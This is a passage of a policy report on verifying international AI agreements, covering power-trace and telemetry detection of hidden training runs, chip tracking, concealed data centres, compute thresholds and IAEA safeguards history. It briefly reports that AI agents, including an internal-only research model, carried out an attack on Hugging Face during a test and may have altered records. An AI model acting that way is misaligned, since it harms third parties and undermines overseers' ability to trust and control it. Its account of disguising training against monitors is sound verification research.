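These limits are cautious because they assume a developer can achieve the most favourable value in every range at once. In practice, the researchers hid work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity while drawing the same total energy as an honest run. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even at 0.41 the evidence that all computation has been accounted for is weak.

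Re-execution shows how much energy the declared work should have used. This would lower the upper limit to about 0.34, but only if the Verifier also knew the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. Otherwise the limit stays near 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of establishing the clock speed is ready for use. They lower the limit to 0.059 with further assumptions, including that the hidden work resembles one of two pieces of a language model that they measured. This figure shows how much the extra information would help, but a Verifier could not rely on it today. The study also covered only one type of chip and took its readings from the chip's own energy counter, so a meter on the supply cable might do worse.

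### Why training has a rhythm

Power readings may be better evidence of the kind of work than of its amount. A large training run divides each step among thousands of chips. The chips compute, then pause to exchange results, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. Power drops by about 30% during each exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference, in which a finished model answers requests, has no such common rhythm because requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work.

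*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested whether a meter on a whole facility could detect this cycle. It used simulated data because companies keep facility-scale measurements private. In each simulation, one main job took nine-tenths of the power that the facility's AI work could draw, while several smaller training jobs ran in the background. The main job was training in some simulations and inference in others. Each recording lasted five minutes.

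The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or networks slow down, so a detector tuned to one fixed frequency soon loses it. The researchers cut each recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measured how strongly the power swung at each of 23 frequencies. An algorithm then searched for the strongest path through these measurements, with a penalty for every jump in frequency. Training produces a strong path whose frequency changes slowly, while inference produces only a weak one.

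When the developer did not try to hide training runs, this method detected at least 96% of them from a single five-minute recording, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run. A fixed-frequency detector did about as well when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but its detection rate fell to 23% under moderate drift. The meter only needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

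Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an honest facility would set off about three alarms daily. The researchers combined the evidence across periods and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% over the full duration of monitoring. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the combined test raised three alarms.

They also simulated eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, and the detector still found at least 95% of recordings in 43 of 46 settings. The most effective disguise they found hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. With the combined test, a Verifier would catch 44% of runs disguised this way within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. But in a small real experiment, a developer using this disguise needed 93% more computation to train a model equally well. That experiment used a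 model with only 30 million parameters, so it is unknown whether a frontier model would need as much extra computation.

These results are promising for a passive sensor, but they depend on the simulation. The simulation's training part follows published measurements, but the researchers wrote the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real data. Ordinary work, such as large batches of inference that repeat the same steps, can also have a rhythm. Batteries that smooth the power supply could remove the signal, and a facility may install them for other reasons.

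### Reading the chips more closely

Sensors on individual chips pick up more detail than a meter on the whole building. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. The study recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a classifier to recognise training. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. Such readings reveal nothing about a model's weights or data, which makes them easier for a developer to accept.

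In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power while the chip updated the weights, because that step mostly involves moving data.

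Both classifiers did worse on disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari played attacker and defender for five rounds, and detection fell to between 43% and 87% when the attacker had studied the classifier and used a method new to it. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises. Their classifier caught at least 99% of cases for three of them, even when it had not seen that disguise before. For the fourth it caught 48–88%, but adding a rule to look for the weight update raised this to at least 98%. These disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

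The two teams disagree about which readings a Verifier can use. Rahman and Tajdari argue that defenders have a structural advantage if the chips have hardware that protects readings from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp object that the developer's software can invent readings or replay old ones, in which case improving the classifier won't help. They are right about today's chips, and Rahman and Tajdari accept this by requiring protected readings. An external sensor avoids the problem, but inspectors would need physical access to the chips and would probably have to be on site continuously.

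Gargiulo and Kulp also suggest that their faster sensor makes disguise harder, and compare their 48–88% with 43% for a similar disguise in the other study. The comparison is rough because the teams used different chips, models and versions of the disguise.

Another disagreement is about whether energy use would reveal hidden work. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, and Rahman and Tajdari treat the extra energy as impossible to hide. The A100 measurements are a reason for caution, because energy per operation varied so much that hidden work could look like declared work that used more energy than usual. The classifiers may still succeed, because they use patterns over time as well as the total.

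It is also unclear how well a classifier works on machines and programs it wasn't trained on. Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on eight types of chip and found it almost perfect on the ninth, as long as workloads weren't disguised. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, had less success when he tried two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings from the same model of chip. One missed a hidden training run. The other detected it but also labelled every recording of a model processing its prompts, an ordinary part of inference, as training. His equipment and test programs differed from theirs, so the result doesn't refute their 97%, but a Verifier would face differences of this kind at every new site.

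### Comparing the current with declared work

Kimpson proposes that the Verifier check whether a chip's activity resembles what the developer declared, rather than look for training. Inspectors first record the chip's electrical current during each kind of declared work. A program learns what these recordings have in common and later raises an alarm when the current looks different. The program needs no examples of forbidden work, so the Verifier does not have to guess how a developer might cheat.

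He tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for only about half an hour, which is too little to show how often false alarms would occur on a busy chip. If 10,000 chips each had one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour.

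The method depends on the quality of the original recordings. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the program usually raises constant alarms whenever the chip does that work, so they soon notice. It is more dangerous if the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, because the program can learn to accept training and then raise no alarm. Kimpson concludes that a lack of alarms is no evidence that the program works. He recommends that inspectors watch the recording process and later run training similar to what a developer might hide, to check that the program raises an alarm.

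The tests used a single small model. A commercial data centre serves many models under changing loads, and inspectors would have to record every kind of work it declares. Kimpson did not test how quickly this task grows. Recordings also become less reliable over time. When he made them on a single day, the program wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

### Six layers and how ready they are

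Baker and colleagues place these methods in a larger six-layer scheme. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers together would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Have chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but verification needs unsolved technical work and perhaps new chips |
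| Network taps | Intercept data between chips and compare it with declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around them |
| Analogue sensors | Estimate total activity from power or similar signals, while secure clusters re-run declared work | Could fit existing chips, but has been tried only on single chips and in simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations in confidence | Could start soon, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
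| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence without the developer's help | Already in use elsewhere, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues (2025) expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The 2026 studies have begun to supply some of the missing measurements, mostly for analogue sensors, but none measured a working data centre from outside, so the overall judgement still seems right.

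The layers may also be less independent than they appear in the list. Network taps and analogue sensors both rely on secure clusters to analyse what they collect, so a developer that found a way to deceive re-execution could weaken both layers at once. Traffic fingerprints also depend on these clusters, although their taps are at the edge of the data centre rather than between the chips.

Taps and sensors might expose trade secrets, and a system that can switch chips off as well as monitor them would give great power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the devices and that several parties approve any enforcement.

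### Permitted and forbidden use

Only some of these methods can distinguish training from inference. The facility power meter can for large synchronised training runs, and the classifiers can for individual chips. The capacity balance and the total energy can't, because they measure only amounts. Kimpson's alarm can't either, since it means only that the work was undeclared. Re-execution can show what a declared job was, and the traffic fingerprints can do the same for any traffic the Verifier asks about.

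Reinforcement learning is an awkward case because the model spends much of the time on inference, generating answers between updates to its weights. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson tested it, and a detector that missed it would leave a serious gap.

Recognising training is not enough if a rule allows some of it, such as fine-tuning, but forbids any run above a certain size. The power meter would pick up the rhythm of both, so the Verifier would have to tell them apart by estimating how much computation each involved. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that total energy only weakly constrains this estimate when a developer is trying to deceive.

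Limits on internal use are even harder to verify. A rule might let a company serve a model to customers but forbid its staff from using a newer version for AI research until outsiders have tested it. Both uses are inference, and they may produce identical readings on a power meter or current sensor, especially if the two versions are the same size. The Verifier would have to know which model ran, who used it and for what purpose.

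Traffic fingerprints come closest to providing this. A request from a company's own staff also enters the data centre from outside, so it leaves a hash. The Verifier could demand the original request and re-run it on the secure cluster to identify the model that answered. A test on that cluster could then check the request against the rule without showing its contents to inspectors. However, the design paper does not develop this test and analyses only customer traffic. Fingerprinting would also miss an agent that worked entirely inside the data centre, for example on the code for the next model, unless its instructions or results crossed the boundary.

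During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents were taking a test, which is inference, so a detector that looked for training would probably have shown nothing unusual. If the test had run in a data centre with fingerprinted traffic, every message to Hugging Face would have left a timestamped hash. A small random sample would probably have missed these messages. But once Hugging Face disclosed the attack, a Verifier could have asked for all the traffic from those days and used the hashes to detect any record that the agents had altered or OpenAI had lost.

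## Finding undeclared chips, data centres and training runs

To find data centres that compute accounting can't cover, a Verifier can track where each AI chip goes after it leaves the factory. It can also look for the buildings, electricity and people that a large computation needs.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using both methods but relying mainly on the first. Most data centres contain no AI chips, small data centres are easy to hide, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

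### Following chips from the factory

In a tracking scheme, inspectors count chips as they leave the factory, and each owner registers where it keeps its chips and to whom it sells them. The registry lists every chip separately, so the scheme covers facilities of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a scheme to work for new chips today, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, only ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits, and a chip factory would be too large and complex to build in secret.

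Inspectors would still have to check that owners had the chips they registered. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose random visits for this purpose. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is:

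1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.95

If only 1,000 chips are diverted, the chance falls to about 26%. The calculation also assumes that nobody can move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, so Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras in the data centres. They estimate that governments could set up a registry in less than a year.

Servers around the world could also locate a chip by sending it signals and timing its replies. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. This takes moments and works for a single chip, but the location is only approximate. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think that today's chips are probably not secure enough to withstand a determined state, and that replacements would take at least two years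 to develop.

A chip that someone has switched off doesn't respond, so the Verifier learns that it is missing but not where it is. Some chips will be lost for innocent reasons, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could use these losses as cover for sending chips to a secret data centre. If owners reported 1% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips as lost, those 202,000 chips would be enough for two very large clusters. Owners could send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make false reports harder.

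Tracking from the factory comes too late for chips that companies have already bought. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips to a specific company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify most of the owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the figure is a judgement because nobody has completed that work.

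Even a chip traced to a lawful buyer may since have been smuggled elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie describe smuggling around US export controls as widespread, but neither they nor Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many chips it involves. A census of existing chips would help. Aarne and Petrie think it could cover nearly all of them, since a few large companies own the vast majority, but they accept that it could not rule out a secret government data centre.

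### Looking for the buildings

The clearest sign of an AI data centre from above is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower beside a building this small is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

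Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, based on a single test in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. A classifier can be tested only on data centres that someone has already identified, so this result is weak evidence of whether it would detect a site whose owner has disguised it.

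Electricity records have a similar limit. AI data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and inspectors could plausibly check that many. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW raises the number to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of other businesses use about as much electricity as a data centre of that size. The records also belong to power companies, so a Verifier would need the companies or their government to cooperate.

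Concealment raises these limits considerably. A state could put AI chips in an ordinary data centre, where satellite images would show nothing unusual, or generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that the US navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a search for buildings might be effective above 50,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit is a fifth of that, but it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They say that under active concealment, a Verifier can't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

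A state might even hide a data centre on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined this possibility in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* for a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s, which would need 150–200 MW. They found that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour, and many repairs require someone to clean or reconnect a cable by hand.

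Heat from a working underwater site would rarely show at the surface, and underwater microphones would be only slightly more useful for finding one. Construction would be much easier to notice, because only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure-resistant hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

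Construction is also the best time to find a site on land, because training can be quick. Under the assumptions used for the table of run times below, 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 29 days. A Verifier who first noticed the site when it began to draw power might have less than a month before training finished.

### Documents, informants and visits

Building permits, equipment orders and company accounts can reveal a site before it is finished. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify large data centres. Smaller sites leave fewer documents and employ fewer people, and a front company can place the equipment orders. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and open sources less robust than their six main layers of verification, so they treat them as supplements.

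Intelligence agencies can look for the people working on undeclared projects as well as the buildings. Aarne and Petrie suggest that they watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes, investigate possible front companies and try to penetrate rival agencies, much as agencies have helped to find undeclared nuclear sites. These methods can work on projects of any size, but a small project gives an agency fewer people to recruit or overhear. Whistleblower programmes are also less likely to expose a small project, because fewer people know about it.

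A tip usually needs further investigation. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which the Verifier can demand to visit a site it suspects. Inspectors could find a cluster of any size if they were in the right room, but they need a lead to know where to look, and a delay in letting them in may give the owner time to remove the chips.

The timings in this table are rough inferences from how each method works.

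| Method | What it can reveal | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Any number of newly made chips | At a sale or the next inspection | Chips sold before tracking began, and smuggling |
| Location checks | Single chips that answer | Moments, once secure chips exist | Stolen keys and chips that someone has switched off |
| Supplier documents and permits | Mostly large sites | Possibly before construction ends | Front companies |
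| Power use | Sites of about 10 MW or more | After the site starts work | Private generators and other steady users |
| Satellite and infrared images | Sites of about 10 MW or more, if nobody hides them | During construction or soon after | Disguised, underground or existing buildings |
| Inspections of suspect sites | Any size, at the place visited | On the day of the visit | Inspectors need a lead and access |
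| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Any size, but large projects more easily | Unpredictable | Few or loyal accomplices |

### Excluding computers that can't support a large run

No Verifier could monitor every computer in the world. For a rule against large training runs, Scher and Thiergart propose first locating AI chips, then excluding those that could not support such a run, and then verifying how the rest are being used. The first exclusion is by chip type, and the definition in US export controls already leaves out most ordinary processors and most graphics chips not intended for data centres. The Verifier might also exclude data centres with only a few AI chips.

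The operator of a site that is too large to exclude could still show that the site is unsuitable for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could then answer text requests, which need little data, but could not exchange the much larger updates that training requires. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. This setup would be less suitable for a company that serves images or video, and a new training method that needed less communication could make training possible despite the slow connections.

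For the remaining chips, the operator would use compute accounting to show that too few chip-hours were left for a violation. This approach spares small users from intrusive checks and concentrates inspectors where a large run is possible. However, it starts with chips that the Verifier has located, so it misses the million or so that may be unaccounted for. It also depends on knowing the smallest cluster size that matters.

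### Runs split across sites

Developers used to need all the chips for a training run in one place or very close together, but this is becoming less true. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, and newer methods let distant sites exchange updates less often. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 US homes, and would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. They think a state would accept splitting the run even if that made it 30% more expensive.

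Splitting a run also gives the Verifier more sites to find. If each of the 20 sites independently had a 5% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 64%. At 1% per site, it would be 18%. But the sites may not be independent, since a disguise that hides one could hide them all. A Verifier who found a single site of 5,000 chips also might not realise that it was part of a larger run.

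To prevent this, a Verifier would have to lower the size at which it excludes a data centre, which would bring in many more ordinary businesses. A developer could also rent chips from several companies, each of which would see only part of the run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers might rent capacity in other countries to get around checks on where chips are. It describes a possible remedy: developers would notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would confirm the notification before providing large amounts of compute. This would work best if cloud companies could compare records, since each might otherwise see only an order too small to report.

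### How a compute threshold wears away

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

t = log(10) / log(g)

Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 FLOP after about 2.1 years. If the factor were 6, this would take only 1.3 years. A law that applied only above 10^26 FLOP would then miss runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP that could produce the same ability.

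The true rate is uncertain, and it may have risen since 2024 because AI now does much of the work of AI research. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has accelerated about twofold (range 1.3 to 3), but this estimate concerns test performance and doesn't translate directly into compute savings. If efficiency gains had accelerated by the same amount from a starting rate of 3, g would now be about 9 (range 4 to 27), and a tenfold fall in the compute needed would take about a year (range 8 to 19 months). The company that made the discoveries would benefit first, and others only as the methods spread.

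Falling compute needs also make a site easier to hide. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of its peak.

| Cluster | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100–200 MW | Very large plant | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
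| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

Each tenfold fall in the compute a training run needs lets a cluster a tenth of the size finish it in the same time. A violator who wanted to complete a 10^26 FLOP run within a year would need a site that satellites can probably see. For a 10^25 FLOP run, a site with 1,000 H100s would be enough, and it would look much like any other commercial building.

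Chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in computation per unit of energy. Combined with a threefold yearly fall in the compute required, this would cut the power needed for a given ability by a factor of 4.8 each year, or tenfold in about 18 months. Someone with a hidden stock of old chips would get only the threefold saving.

One response is to set the threshold low from the start. Four of Koopmanschap and Barten's eight proposals would prohibit training above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the lowest limit, as part of an agreement led by the United States and China. They would also monitor training from 10^22 FLOP and clusters from 16 H100s. Choosing 10^24 instead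 of 10^26 gains about 4.2 years if g is 3, or 2.6 years if it is 6. The drawback is that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, and satellites would not detect them. Such an agreement would depend almost entirely on tracking chips and on people willing to talk.

Aarne and Petrie argue that falling compute requirements matter less than they seem to. The discoveries that lower them also help developers with the most compute, so the largest clusters should continue to produce the most capable models, and those models could help defend against weaker ones. A Verifier would then need to monitor only the frontier as it moves. This argument is reasonable for a rule about who leads in AI, but much less reassuring for a danger that arises at a fixed level of capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, unless defences improve as quickly as the ability spreads.

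### Small runs and models derived from others

Even a threshold that kept up with progress would miss some training. A developer can give a finished model a dangerous skill through further training that uses a small fraction of the original compute. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for such post-training, a tenth of their limit for a full run. A run below that limit could still matter if the starting model were capable enough.

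Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger one's outputs, makes a developer's own compute an even poorer guide to how capable its models are. Anthropic claims that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones partly by distilling American models on a large scale and partly by exploiting loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with these developers, so its account is not impartial.

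To solve this, the Verifier would have to know who has access to powerful models, because searching for more data centres wouldn't help. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a small number of secure data centres, and Aarne and Petrie propose chips that block transfers of the weights to unapproved hardware. Neither measure would stop a customer from distilling a model, which only requires sending requests and saving the answers.

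### What public models reveal about hidden runs

Aarne and Petrie also describe a check that doesn't require finding a hidden site. It uses flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed design in which a secure processor beside each AI chip can confirm what the chip has done. Developers would use these chips to produce a verifiable record of each significant training run. Observers would then try to match every publicly available model to a record. If every model matched, none would have come from an unverified run, and Aarne and Petrie infer that a significant unverified run would then be unlikely to have happened.

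The matching is feasible, but the strength of the evidence would vary. If the developer also serves the model from chips with these processors, the processors can confirm that customers are using the model in the record. Otherwise, observers would have to compare the served model's answers and performance with those of a verified copy, which gives weaker evidence.

The last step depends on the assumption that anyone who carried out a large run would release the resulting model. Suppose a Verifier initially sees a 10% chance that a company has conducted a hidden run, and thinks such a company would release the model 90% of the time. If every public model has a match, the chance of a hidden run falls to about 1.1%. If the company would release the model only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 8.2%. If the company would never release it, the chance stays at 10%, because the Verifier would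 see the same public models with or without a hidden run.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a developer might train a forbidden model purely for internal use, but argue that as the most advanced models grow more expensive, companies become less likely to spend so much on something they can't sell. That was a fair commercial argument in 2025, but events in 2026 have weakened it. An internal-only research model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after paying to train it. A company can also profit from a model it never releases if the model writes the company's code and speeds up its research.

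The cost argument also concerns the most advanced models of the day. The cost of obtaining a particular dangerous ability falls every year, and a government may not need to sell the model at all. Aarne and Petrie accept that governments could continue an AI race in secret if checks were limited to certain data centres.

A developer could profit publicly from a hidden model without failing the check. It might train a large model in secret, distil it into a smaller one on verified chips, and release only the smaller model. Observers would find a genuine record for the released model. They might become suspicious if the record showed that the training data came from an unknown model, but it would show this only if the developer had agreed to disclose the data's source.

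## How nuclear safeguards came to look for undeclared activity

Inspectors can verify everything a state has declared and still miss a secret bomb programme, just as they could miss an AI developer's hidden data centre. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned this in Iraq in 1991. Its inspectors had mostly audited material that governments declared, but they have since tried to assess each state's nuclear activity as a whole.

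The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires all members except five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards and not to build nuclear weapons.

### Auditing declared material

Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on a model from the early 1970s, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the inventory that a facility has to submit. It lists the type, quantity, location and physical form of all the material, with any changes since the last report. Inspectors compare it with the facility's books, count the items, and weigh or sample some of them. They then work out whether anything is missing:

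material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium. It receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends the year with 590 kg, so 10 kg is unaccounted for. That is more than enough for a bomb. But plutonium in liquids, pipes and waste is hard to measure. If the uncertainty (one standard deviation) is 1% of what the plant receives, or 80 kg, a 10 kg gap could easily be measurement error. If inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, a theft would have to reach about 264 kg (3.3 × 80 kg) for them to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Inspectors at large plants therefore also measure material during the year and watch how it moves.

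Inspectors don't have to measure everything again at each visit. Once they have measured a container, they can put a tamper-evident seal on it, and cameras record what happens between visits. These measures are most useful for solid items such as fuel rods, which inspectors can count one by one.

The IAEA bases its targets on two figures. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The timeliness goal is the period within which inspectors aim to detect that a significant quantity is missing, based roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

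| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Material accounting tests whether a state's declaration is correct, but it tests whether the declaration is complete only inside the declared plants. INFCIRC/153 gave the IAEA the right to make sure that safeguards covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not. In practice, on routine inspections, inspectors went only to agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but before 1991 it had never used this power to look for an undeclared site.

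### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year to check the enriched uranium fuel of its research reactors, and they found the fuel in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons programme and to let inspectors visit sites they chose. Within months, the inspectors uncovered several undeclared projects to enrich uranium, that is, to raise its share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The largest project used electromagnetic separators, a method from the Second World War that most experts considered obsolete. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors came upon trucks carrying the separators away.

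Some of the undeclared work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. They had missed the weapons programme even though they had checked nearly all the declared material on the site.

Iraq had also planned to divert declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded fuel before inspectors could notice. The war interrupted the work, and the IAEA learned of it only in 1995, when a senior official defected. Accurate records of the material would have been little help if Iraq had built a bomb before the next inspection.

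Iraq is weaker evidence about how easily inspectors can find a hidden programme. Inspectors there had intelligence from other governments, and they could go almost anywhere because Iraq had just lost a war. Few states would accept that much access in peacetime.

### North Korea and South Africa

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. In its first declaration, the country reported about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and laboratories found signs in them of separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

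They could date the work by measuring the decay of plutonium-241, an isotope (a form of an element with a particular mass) that turns into americium-241. Half of it decays in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. The plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same operation.

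The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. US satellite images pointed to two sites that might hold waste from the undeclared operations. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council but never resolved the discrepancy.

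South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and announced in March 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. The IAEA had to establish that South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium, because the country might have kept enough for another bomb.

Inspectors went back through years of operating records from the enrichment plant. Enrichment divides uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and waste with less, so the uranium-235 in the two streams has to add up to the amount that entered:

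uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in waste

The balance is sensitive to small errors because there is so much waste. If inspectors overestimate the uranium-235 content of 400 tonnes of waste by 0.01 percentage points, they attribute 40 kg too much uranium-235 to the waste and overlook the same amount in the product, which is more than one significant quantity. The first calculations for South Africa showed apparent discrepancies. After more work on the records, the IAEA judged that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration.

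South Africa let inspectors visit places it had not declared and speak to people who had worked on the weapons. In both countries, the IAEA could check the official account against physical evidence. Only South Africa provided the access needed to resolve the questions, and even there the IAEA could only judge that the figures were consistent, because no measurement could prove that nothing remained.

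### Wider access after 1997

The IAEA tightened its methods after these cases, partly under powers it already had. Other changes needed states' consent, so in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a second agreement that each state could sign alongside its existing safeguards agreement.

A state with a protocol in force has to declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, every building on a nuclear site, and exports of certain equipment. Iraq would have had to declare the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors can use these declarations to compare a state's activities with one another. For example, a country that makes centrifuges (the spinning machines that now do most enrichment) but declares no plant to put them in would need to explain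 what they are for.

The protocol also gives inspectors complementary access, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two if they are already on the site. They may use it to check that a nuclear site contains nothing undeclared, or to resolve a question about another location. They may not routinely check every declared location, and the state can restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets. The access is much broader than under INFCIRC/153 but much narrower than what Iraq had to accept.

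At these locations, inspectors can take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth and sending it to a laboratory. The laboratory can measure the proportions of uranium isotopes in a particle too small to see. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, so a particle with a much higher share means that someone enriched uranium there or brought enriched uranium in from elsewhere.

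Krawec describes three streams of information that analysts combine to judge a state as a whole: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, scientific papers and information from other governments. One database gathers public material twice a day and tags it by country and facility, and analysts then confirm or discard each entry. The streams overlap deliberately, because facts in one may contradict a false statement in another.

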